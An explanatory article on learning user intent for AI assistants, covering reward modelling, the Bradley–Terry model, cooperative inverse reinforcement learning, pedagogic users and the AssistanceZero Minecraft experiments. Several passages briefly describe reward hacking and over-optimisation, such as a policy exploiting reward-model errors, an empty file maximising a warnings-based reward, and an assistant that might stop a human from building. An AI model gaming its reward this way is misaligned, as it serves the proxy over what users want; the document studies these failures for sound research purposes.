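# Learning a reward model of user intent from interactive assistance

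## What does it mean to learn a reward from a user?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from what they say and do, such as a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two answers or a plain request. From this evidence the system estimates a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for those closer to what the person wants. Researchers developed this approach because nobody can write such a rule by hand for most everyday work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) points out that games come with a score, but ordering food, answering email and software engineering do not. In those tasks the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions.

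A user who opens a 400-line script in a coding assistant and types "clean up this file" could have many different goals. The user may want only consistent indentation, because a colleague will review the changes tomorrow and a long list of edits would make the important one hard to find. Another user might want the unused functions removed and the long ones split up. A third might want the commented-out experiments deleted, unless they are the only record of a method worth returning to. A simple hand-written reward rule works badly here. If a developer rewards the assistant for each style warning that disappears, deleting the whole file earns the maximum reward, because an empty file has no warnings.

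The user's intent, often written as θ in this field, is the goal behind the request. The assistant cannot observe θ directly, so it has to infer it from the words of the request, the file and what the user does next.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including the contents of the file, the conversation so far and the output of the last test run. An *action* is anything the assistant can do next, such as deleting a function, running the tests or asking a question. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The reward function r scores the action taken in that state.

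A session has many steps, so training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones marked down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training.

The discount factor γ and the horizon can both change what the assistant does even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose the assistant can either delete an apparently unused function at once or first ask whether anything depends on it. Deleting pleases the user now (reward 2), has no effect at the next step, and breaks another program at the step after that (−3). Asking is a small nuisance (−0.5) but leads to the right edit one step later (2). With γ = 0.9, deleting returns 2 − 0.81 × 3 = −0.43 and asking returns −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3, so the assistant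 should ask. With γ = 0.5, deleting returns 1.25 and asking returns 0.5, so it should delete. With a horizon of one step, only the immediate rewards of 2 and −0.5 count, so it should also delete.

Language models have often been trained with a horizon of a single response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that many methods treat the prompt as the state, the whole response as a single action, and each prompt as independent of the others.

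### From comparisons to a policy

Reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues named and set out as a research programme, starts with comparisons. The assistant produces two cleaned-up versions of the file, a and b, and a person picks the better one. Picking is often much easier than writing the ideal version, and people are more consistent when comparing versions than when scoring them.

A developer then fits a *reward model*, a reward function learned from data about people and usually a neural network, so that its numbers predict the choices. For a language assistant, the usual recipe is to take an existing language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that produces one number. The standard link between those numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

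P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a large gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often one player beats another from the gap between their ratings. The formula is also a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's wants affect their behavior.

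Suppose the reward model currently gives 1.5 to version a, which only fixes the formatting, and 0.5 to version b, which restructures the code. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick a about 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice. If the user picks a, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the user picks b, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the gap is about 2.7 times as large. Over thousands of comparisons, the rewards settle at values that match how often people chose each kind of edit.

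Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the formula's predictions, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues stress. The size of a difference reflects how reliably people choose one option and is weak evidence of how much they care. If 99 users in 100 prefer a file that ends with a blank line, the fitted gap is about 4.6. If 73 in 100 prefer the version that does not lose their data, the gap is about 1. A policy that maximises these rewards can therefore sacrifice something important for something that users merely agree on.

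Finally, the developer trains the policy to produce responses that score well under the reward model. The model is only a *proxy reward*, a learned stand-in for the *true reward*, which is what the user actually wants, so the usual objective includes a brake:

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. The constant τ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, training tends to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors, and past some point the true reward falls as the reward model's score rises, which researchers call over-optimisation.

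### The experiments behind the method

Researchers had learned rewards from human ratings and rankings for years, mostly in small problems. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They hid the built-in score of several Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. Across eight robotics tasks, training on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real one. The Atari games were harder. The system improved on most of them with 5,500 comparisons, but it never cleared the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

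The best-known demonstration used a task with no built-in score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in under an hour. They could recognize a good backflip, though they could not easily have written a formula for one.

Two details of the set-up matter for assistants. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. They also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trained. When they collected them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy pursued that part. In Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies.

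The contractors in these experiments, however, judged clips against a one- or two-sentence description of the task, so they already knew the goal. The system learned what a stated goal looks like on a screen, which is easier than inferring the unstated purpose of a request like "clean up this file."

A year later, Leike and colleagues addressed the wider problem of alignment, which they defined as building agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They split it into learning *what* to achieve (the reward model) and learning *how* to achieve it (the policy). This lets a developer examine the objective separately from the behaviour, or substitute a more capable policy later. They explicitly assumed that a system can learn user intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption is less reliable in the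 coding case. Reading a list of edits is quicker than making them, but a reader will miss that a deleted function mattered to another program unless they know that program exists.

### What developers reward now

Developers now use preference models alongside other sources of reward. The comparisons often come from another language model instead of a person, which is much cheaper but adds that model's biases to the data. In mathematics and programming, developers use *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the answer and returns, say, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues regard these as a complement to human feedback rather than a replacement, because automatic checks usually capture a narrow part of quality. For example, a developer can reward the coding assistant when the script still passes its tests, but careful reformatting, renaming and restructuring would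 all pass, so the tests cannot show which edit the user wanted.

For open-ended work many developers have turned to *rubrics*, lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, uses a weighted average:

reward = (sum of weight × score over all criteria) / (sum of weights)

A rubric for the clean-up might give weight 5 to unchanged behaviour, 3 to leaving unrelated code alone and 2 to consistent names. An edit that meets the first and last criteria but rewrites unrelated code scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Unlike with a preference model, anyone can see why the edit lost 0.3 points. However, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubric scoring depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

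These sources of reward work together in practice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports from developers as signs that rubrics and programmatic checks matter in large-scale training too. But a rubric is still a proxy, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises, because training pushes the policy to satisfy the judge and the criteria as written. A rubric also moves the guesswork about θ to an earlier stage, since whoever sets the weight on "leave unrelated code alone" has already decided what sort of clean-up users want.

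### Instruction, intent, preference and welfare

"What the user wants" can mean at least four things, and a reward can track any of them.

The *instruction* is the request as worded, such as "clean up this file." The *intent* is the goal behind it, perhaps to make the file readable before tomorrow's review. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, and it applies well beyond the current task. The same user may like short functions, dislike being asked questions, and prefer a finished job tonight to a better one tomorrow. *Welfare* is what is good for the user, whether or not the user wants it. A student who asks an assistant to tidy every assignment may get the code they intended and preferred but learn less than they needed to.

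A comparison is evidence only of what a person prefers at the moment of choosing. A user who approves the deletion of a function on Monday and discovers on Thursday that it broke the program would label the same pair of edits differently on the two days. A developer who wants the reward to reflect intent or welfare therefore has to choose carefully whom to ask, what to ask and how long afterward to ask.

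OpenAI took a position on these distinctions in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models have to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand human intentions and values. The revised Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, so they are strong but incomplete evidence of intent.

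In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the Spec also faults a model that follows instructions only literally or chases immediate approval. It equally faults one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that puts the model's judgment in place of the user's. For example, a user may later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its own forecast of regret as a decision the user has already made. In the terms above, a guess about the user's welfare or future preferences can justify asking a question, but not making the choice for them.

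The AI commentator Mowshowitz thinks the general approach is sound but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. The Spec is also a statement of aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new ways to train them.

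### Two ways to use what the user reveals

In reward modelling, a developer learns a reward first and then optimises it. People compare outputs, a model is trained to turn their choices into numbers, and the policy learns to score well. Alternatively, the assistant can infer the reward while it is helping. It keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible intents θ, and updates it with each thing the user says or does. Researchers formalise this as an assistance game, in which user and assistant share a reward function that only the user knows at the start. Given the request "clean up this file", a policy trained by reward modelling makes the edit that raters have tended to prefer. An assistant with a belief over θ might fix the indentation, which nearly every reading of the request allows, and ask before deleting anything. Christiano and colleagues noted that their reward-modelling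 method fits the assistance-game framework as a special case in which the human can only state preferences. They also kept a rough measure of uncertainty by fitting several reward models and asking people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. But they trained the policy on the average of those models, so two actions could receive the same reward even if the predictions were close together for one and far apart for the other.

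## How can an assistant infer a goal while it is helping?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the assistance game its standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older method in which a system observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is close to optimal, and works out which reward function would explain it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with building an assistant this way. A system that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should learn to get coffee for the person. Giving the system the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward easily fixes this. The harder problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would also show where the spare supplies are and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot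 plate too long, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. The older method excludes this kind of teaching and questioning because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

### The rules of the game

For a user who has asked a coding assistant to clean up a file, the game has these parts:

- S, the set of states.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the user (the human) and to the assistant (the robot). The user can edit, approve, undo or type a message, and the assistant can edit, ask or wait.
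- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′ after both players act.
- Θ, the set of possible intents, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward for a pair of actions in a given state if the user's intent is θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and intent.
- γ, the discount factor.

At the start of the game, the user's intent θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the user learns its value. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choices and receive the same reward. The assistant's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the user's behaviour is its main evidence about θ. The game also makes the *static-preference assumption* that θ stays fixed, so one reward function describes the user throughout.

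A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected return averaged over the prior. The reward function includes no bonus for teaching or learning, so both are worthwhile only because an assistant that knows more about θ can earn more reward for both players later.

### From hidden goals to a shared game

The idea grew out of earlier work on software helpers. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The user picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list. The user and the assistant then take turns. The assistant can see everything except the goal, and it can choose to do nothing.

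Fern and colleagues treated the user as part of the environment. A fixed policy, which does not have to be a good one, gives the probability of each user action in each state under each goal. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary planning problem in which each of its actions leads to a user reaction with known probabilities. Because the goal is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state. The goal never changes during the task, and each user action is evidence about it. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which applies assistance games to a vast number of possible goals, uses the term *best response* for the assistant policy that earns the most reward against a fixed user policy.

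Solving such a problem exactly is hard because the assistant has to plan for every belief it might form. If the user can choose from 20 actions at each step, there are about ten trillion sequences over ten steps, and each may leave the assistant with a different belief. The number of possible goals also grows quickly with the number of preferences. Thirty independent yes-or-no preferences about code style give more than a billion possible values of θ, and an exact update revises the probability of each one after every action.

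Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect on the world. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, not always in a reasonable time. Their proof uses an artificial task in which each possible goal is one clause of a logical formula. The user sets half of the variables at random, the assistant sets the others, and the assistant earns a reward if the hidden clause is true. To guarantee that reward, the assistant must make every clause true whatever the user does, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. But the assistant learns nothing about the goal from the user's actions in this task, and they considered it far from realistic assistance.

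They therefore studied an easier case, in which the assistant offers a shortcut before each of the user's actions. If the shortcut suits the goal, the user takes it and the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the user carries on without penalty. A simple policy that does not plan ahead does nearly as well here as an assistant that knows the goal from the start. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the prior, a measure of the initial uncertainty. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the entropy is 10 bits, so the assistant misses at most ten shortcuts on average, however long the task. They also tested more general versions of the approach with people playing two game-like tasks and in a program that predicts which folder a user is looking for. They found that the assistants saved users considerable effort. However, the guarantee depends on bad suggestions carrying no penalty,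 which is roughly true when an assistant suggests a folder but not when it deletes a function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the user a second player in the model, who can choose actions partly to teach the assistant. Planning for two cooperating players with private information is usually far harder than solving a POMDP, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is an exception because θ is the only private information. Their proof uses a hypothetical coordinator who, before the user learns θ, gives the user a rule for what to do under each possible θ and gives the assistant a rule for how to respond. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, so it faces a single-agent problem in which only θ is unknown. The assistant can therefore act optimally using the current state and its belief about θ, without the full history.

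The coordinator is only a mathematical device, since nobody can program a user to follow a rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how a real user and assistant would reach compatible policies.

### Updating a belief

Suppose the request "clean up this file" could mean that the user wants the code restructured (goal A) or only the formatting fixed (goal B). The assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each goal. It then sees the user split a long function in two by hand.

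To learn from this, the assistant needs a human model. A common choice is a *Boltzmann-rational* user, who chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Say the user was choosing between splitting the function and fixing some indentation, and that splitting is worth 1 more under goal A and 1 less under goal B. The probability of splitting is then σ(1) = 0.731 under A and 0.269 under B. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to an action instead of a stated preference. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

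P(A | split) = (0.731 × 0.5) / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.731

If the user then splits another function, the same calculation raises the probability of A from 0.731 to about 0.881. Each split multiplies the odds of A by 0.731 / 0.269, or about 2.7.

Now suppose the assistant can help by restructuring the rest of the file. This is worth 1 if the goal is A and −4 if it is B, because the user would then have to find and reverse many unwanted edits. If the assistant assigns probability p to A, the expected value of helping is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

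| Splits seen | Belief in A | Expected value of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.76 |

The assistant should wait after the first split, even though A is already much more likely than B, because the penalty for a mistake is four times the reward for a success. It should help after the second split.

The answer depends on the designer's numbers. If only one user in five who types this request wants restructuring, the prior for A is 0.2 and the belief after two splits is just 0.65, so the assistant should wait for a third. If the designer assumes that users choose more reliably, so that the same choice has a probability of 0.881 instead of 0.731, a single split is enough. The calculation also treats the two splits as independent evidence. If a user splits two functions because of one decision, perhaps to fix a single bug,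 the assistant counts more evidence than it has.

In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how reliable an assistant assumed the observed behaviour to be. The assistant learned nothing when it assumed the behaviour was random. It also did badly when it assumed the behaviour was perfect, because many reward functions have the same best route and it could not tell them apart. It did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise.

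The assistant cannot infer the right goal if Θ doesn't include it, however much evidence it sees. A user splitting functions to prepare a lecture on programming wants neither A nor B, but the assistant will still divide all its belief between them. In the dissertation *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed a robot that learns from a person's orders but whose model omits something the person cares about. Such a robot can keep making mistakes indefinitely. Hadfield-Menell also argues that uncertainty about the reward can give an assistant a reason to seek human supervision.

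### One policy that learns and acts

Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a single policy should both learn what the user wants and act on it. Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL that in what he called the reward-learning paradigm, separate modules do the learning and the acting. The acting module cannot ask questions, and the learning module has no information about what the acting module will need.

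In Shah's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies have the same crust. It can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. This plan relies on an answer that the robot does not have yet. A two-module system could either guess the filling or make dinner late by waiting for Alice before starting.

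With a combined policy, an assistant can also judge which questions are worth asking. Shah imagined a household robot whose only initial task is to learn its owner's reward function. It asks when the owner likes to eat, then what colour the owner would paint the house, and eventually where the owner would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All these questions are relevant to the reward function, but most of the answers will never affect the robot's actions. A robot that plans its own actions can postpone the question about aliens until it is likely to need the answer.

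In the clean-up example, the assistant's belief in A is 0.731 after one split. Suppose a question reveals the goal but annoys the user slightly, for a penalty of 0.2. The assistant can then restructure the file if the goal is A and leave it alone otherwise, for an expected value of 0.731 − 0.2 = 0.531. If it instead waits for one more action and helps only if that is also a split, the expected value is about 0.245, so it should ask. But if the user can easily undo a bad restructuring, so that the penalty for a mistake is 0.2 instead of 4, helping at once has an expected value of about 0.677 and the question is no longer worthwhile. The assistant is equally uncertain about θ in both cases, so a system that chose questions only by how much they reduced its uncertainty would treat the two cases the same.

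Third, the assistant can learn from behaviour that the user never meant as feedback. Shah described a robot that is loading the dishwasher when someone starts to collect ingredients for a pie. The robot can infer the goal and fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A reward-learning system could help only the next time, after watching someone make the whole dish.

Shah and colleagues also showed that the two approaches are equivalent if the assistant finishes communicating before it starts acting. Reward learning is therefore a restricted form of assistance, and an optimal assistant without that restriction can do at least as well. They also considered having the two modules take turns, with perhaps ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting, but Shah said that this does not work either because the modules still do not plan together.

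The argument is about how an assistant behaves when someone uses it. As Shah pointed out, an assistant trained on human feedback can still behave as the assistance model recommends. A coding assistant trained with a reward model may well fix the indentation, ask about deletions and then continue. So the argument is an objection to fixing the objective before the work starts, not to using reward modelling for training.

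Shah also acknowledged that an optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function the user might have and update them all as it watches, which is not computationally feasible for a large set. Turning the game into a POMDP does not remove the difficulty, since solving a POMDP requires the same kind of calculation. The 2020 paper compares agents assumed to be optimal and does not explain how to build one. Shah still thought the principle should guide the design of AI systems, but had no plans for more technical work on it.

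### When users teach

In the examples so far, the user's actions are informative by accident. But a user who knows that the assistant is learning may choose an action because it is informative. Researchers call such a user *pedagogic*, and they call an assistant *pragmatic* if it assumes the user chooses actions this way. A *literal* user ignores how actions affect what the assistant learns, and a literal assistant assumes the user does so.

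Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show why teaching can be useful. A user makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the user and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

A user with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly more. A literal user makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the user instead makes one of each item, worth 1, the robot concludes that the user values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The user gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later.

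A user should teach in this way when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better once θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, it remains better up to 51/92. A literal user would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

In the navigation task, a demonstrator drove a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. A literal demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A pedagogic one also visited another good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features to learn, robots that watched the pedagogic demonstrations did better on all three measures. Both demonstrators were computer programs, and the pedagogic one knew which learning algorithm the robot was using, so the experiment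 shows how much there is to gain from teaching but not whether people teach this way.

An assistant often cannot tell whether a user is teaching, and the wrong assumption distorts what it infers. Suppose that half of users want only the indentation fixed and half want a full clean-up. Those who want only the indentation fixed always type "fix the indentation." A literal user who wants a full clean-up is equally likely to type that or "clean up everything," since both describe something they want. A literal assistant that reads "fix the indentation" therefore assigns a probability of 2/3 to the user wanting only the indentation fixed. A pragmatic assistant assumes the user is pedagogic and would have typed "clean up everything" if they wanted a full clean-up, so it becomes certain that they want only the indentation fixed.

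If the users are literal, the pragmatic assistant misinterprets a third of the users who type "fix the indentation," and it is too certain to ask what they meant. If the users are pedagogic and the assistant is literal, it is less certain than it could be and may ask an unnecessary question. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proved that in any game where the two players share a payoff, the literal interpretation is more robust to a mistake about which kind of user the assistant faces. The paper's experiments with human data supported this and showed how sensitive the pedagogic assumption is to error.

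The office-supplies example helps explain the result. The user who made one of each chose the best action for a robot that interprets actions literally, so that robot already gets most of the benefit of being taught. A pragmatic assistant paired with a literal user reads hints into the user's actions that the user did not intend.

The risk increases when the user and the assistant rely on a code. Hadfield-Menell studied an assistant that helps someone who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the user treats each action purely as a message, but performance can be arbitrarily bad if the assistant decodes the messages differently from how the user encodes them.

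### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Real users and assistants cannot agree on a code in advance, so they have to develop one by working together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to do this. The paper studies a game with T rounds. In each round, the user has a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

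To measure success, they defined *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned)

The target is a fraction α, between 0 and 1, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Their algorithms work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, the target is about 569, and a user and assistant who earned 540 would have a regret of about 29.

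Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The rate improves to roughly √T if the user and assistant start with a shared table that translates sequences of user actions into assistant policies. The user can then announce a change of plan directly, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than a logarithmic factor.

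The proof treats the assistant's policy as a codebook with one response for each user action. The user can then pick the action whose response is best for the current θ. Adding a new response helps less when the codebook already has good ones, a property called submodularity. Because of this property, efficient methods can choose a set of responses guaranteed to achieve at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best possible value.

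An assistant that starts with the most widely useful edit can end up satisfying fewer preferences overall. Suppose there are six possible preferences, two user signals and three possible edits. Edit X satisfies preferences 1 to 4, Y satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and Z satisfies 3, 4 and 6. If the assistant picks X first, it can then add only one more preference, for a total of five, while Y and Z together satisfy all six. With six preferences, a computer can check every pair of edits, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check as the problem grows.

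Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that no efficient learning algorithm can beat this limit of 1 − 1/e in every assistance game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that researchers believe are intractable. Choosing the best codebook is at least as hard as maximum coverage, the problem of picking a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. Computer scientists have known since the 1990s that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. The limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a particular game.

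Several conditions separate these guarantees from everyday use. The assistant observes the reward after each round, as if the user gave an honest score every time, whereas in the 2016 game it has to infer the reward from the user's behaviour. The user also has to follow an algorithm that computes a good pair of policies, rarely changes them and plays the user's policy while the assistant adapts. Learning may also be slow. If the user and the assistant have ten actions each, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing until well after a hundred million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the bound may be pessimistic, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that its dependence on the number of actions could probably be tighter.

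Preferences can change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before play begins. If preferences can react to past play, no algorithm succeeds in the worst case. With three possible preferences and two user signals, an adversary who picks each preference this way can force regret of at least T/6, so the average regret never vanishes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, such as a user and an assistant spending an afternoon on the same file.

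## Can the inference work with a vast number of possible goals?

Exact inference is infeasible for most real work, so researchers have tried two kinds of approximation. One is to train a neural network in advance, on many simulated sessions, to guess goals well and act sensibly on its guesses. The other is to wait until a request arrives, then have a language model list a few plausible intents to weigh against each other.

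### Building houses from a hidden blueprint

Most earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used a task with about 10^400 goals.

A person builds a house out of blocks in the video game Minecraft with an AI assistant. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, which the assistant can't see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Either player can wait, move, break a block or place one. That makes more than 20,000 actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

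The reward for each step is the reduction in *edit distance*, the smallest number of blocks someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the goal. A correct block therefore earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant's next block is right with probability p, its average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. It should place the block only if p is above 0.5, unless it expects to learn something useful from the attempt.

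Laidlaw and colleagues began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely when the results that follow are better than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the goal, but it learned to do almost nothing when the goal was hidden. An untrained assistant chooses blocks more or less at random and gets most of them wrong, so early in training it mainly learns that touching blocks loses reward. It could do better only by learning to predict the house. The reward is a very noisy signal for learning this because sensible guesses are sometimes wrong, the human's actions also change the shared reward, and a session can last 1,500 steps.

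They then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing correct ones, which helped a little. They warned that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may gain by stopping the human from building.

### Predicting first, then planning

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with *tree search*, in which a program simulates many possible continuations before it moves. In chess the rules determine what each move leads to. In an assistance game the program knows neither the human's next move nor the reward, so the network has to predict both. It has four outputs, called heads:

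- a policy head, which suggests promising actions;
- a value head, which estimates the reward still to come;
- a goal head, which gives a probability for each kind of block at each position in the finished house;
- a human-action head, which predicts what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the program runs many short simulations. In each one, it picks a promising assistant action, draws a human action from the predictions, works out the resulting state and uses the goal head to calculate the expected reward. When a simulation reaches a situation the search has not explored, the value head estimates the remaining reward. The program averages the results for each opening action and runs more simulations of the better ones. During training, the policy head learns to imitate the search's choices. The researchers know the true house in every simulated session, so they can train the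 goal head to predict it.

The goal head makes the number of goals manageable by predicting only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, whereas an exact belief over goals would need 10^400. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of any next action because each action changes a single block. They cannot represent combinations, such as a house whose walls are either all stone or all wood. But the network makes new predictions after every step, so one stone block can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

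Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant over 1,000 sessions with a simulated human, on houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Part of goal built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human finished more of the house with 21% fewer actions. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off search after training and used only the policy head. Its advantage over PPO therefore came from what it had learned, not from extra computation during the game.

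### Choosing the simulated human

An assistant trained this way learns to work with a program, so it may be useless to real players if the program does not behave like a human player. The researchers compared eight models of human behavior, using recordings of five people building houses, half the sessions alone and half with an experienced player's help.

Two of the models were trained purely to earn reward, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. After ten minutes, both had built at least 99% of a house, while real players had built 80%. Both were very poor at predicting what real players did, and assistants trained with them performed worst. So the Boltzmann formula is convenient for calculating a belief, but it was a bad description of how people build a house.

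Three other models imitated the recordings. They predicted individual actions well but had built at most 41% of the house after ten minutes, apparently because small errors accumulated. The last three combined imitation with planning by searching for rewarding actions among those a person would likely take. The one the researchers chose for their main experiments had built 75% of the house after ten minutes and 91% after twenty, compared with 80% and 95% for people. It also predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation did.

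With this model as the human, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built more like today's commercial ones. The first acted when it was confident of what the human would do next, as code-completion tools do. The second also learned to imitate an expert human helper. The first reduced the human's actions from 245 to 240, the second to 241, and AssistanceZero to 179. They did not run a full comparison with reward modelling, because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left was better than a step up.

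Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order and without knowing which helper they had. They rated the helpfulness of the imitator 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero's ability to learn from corrections impressed them most. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

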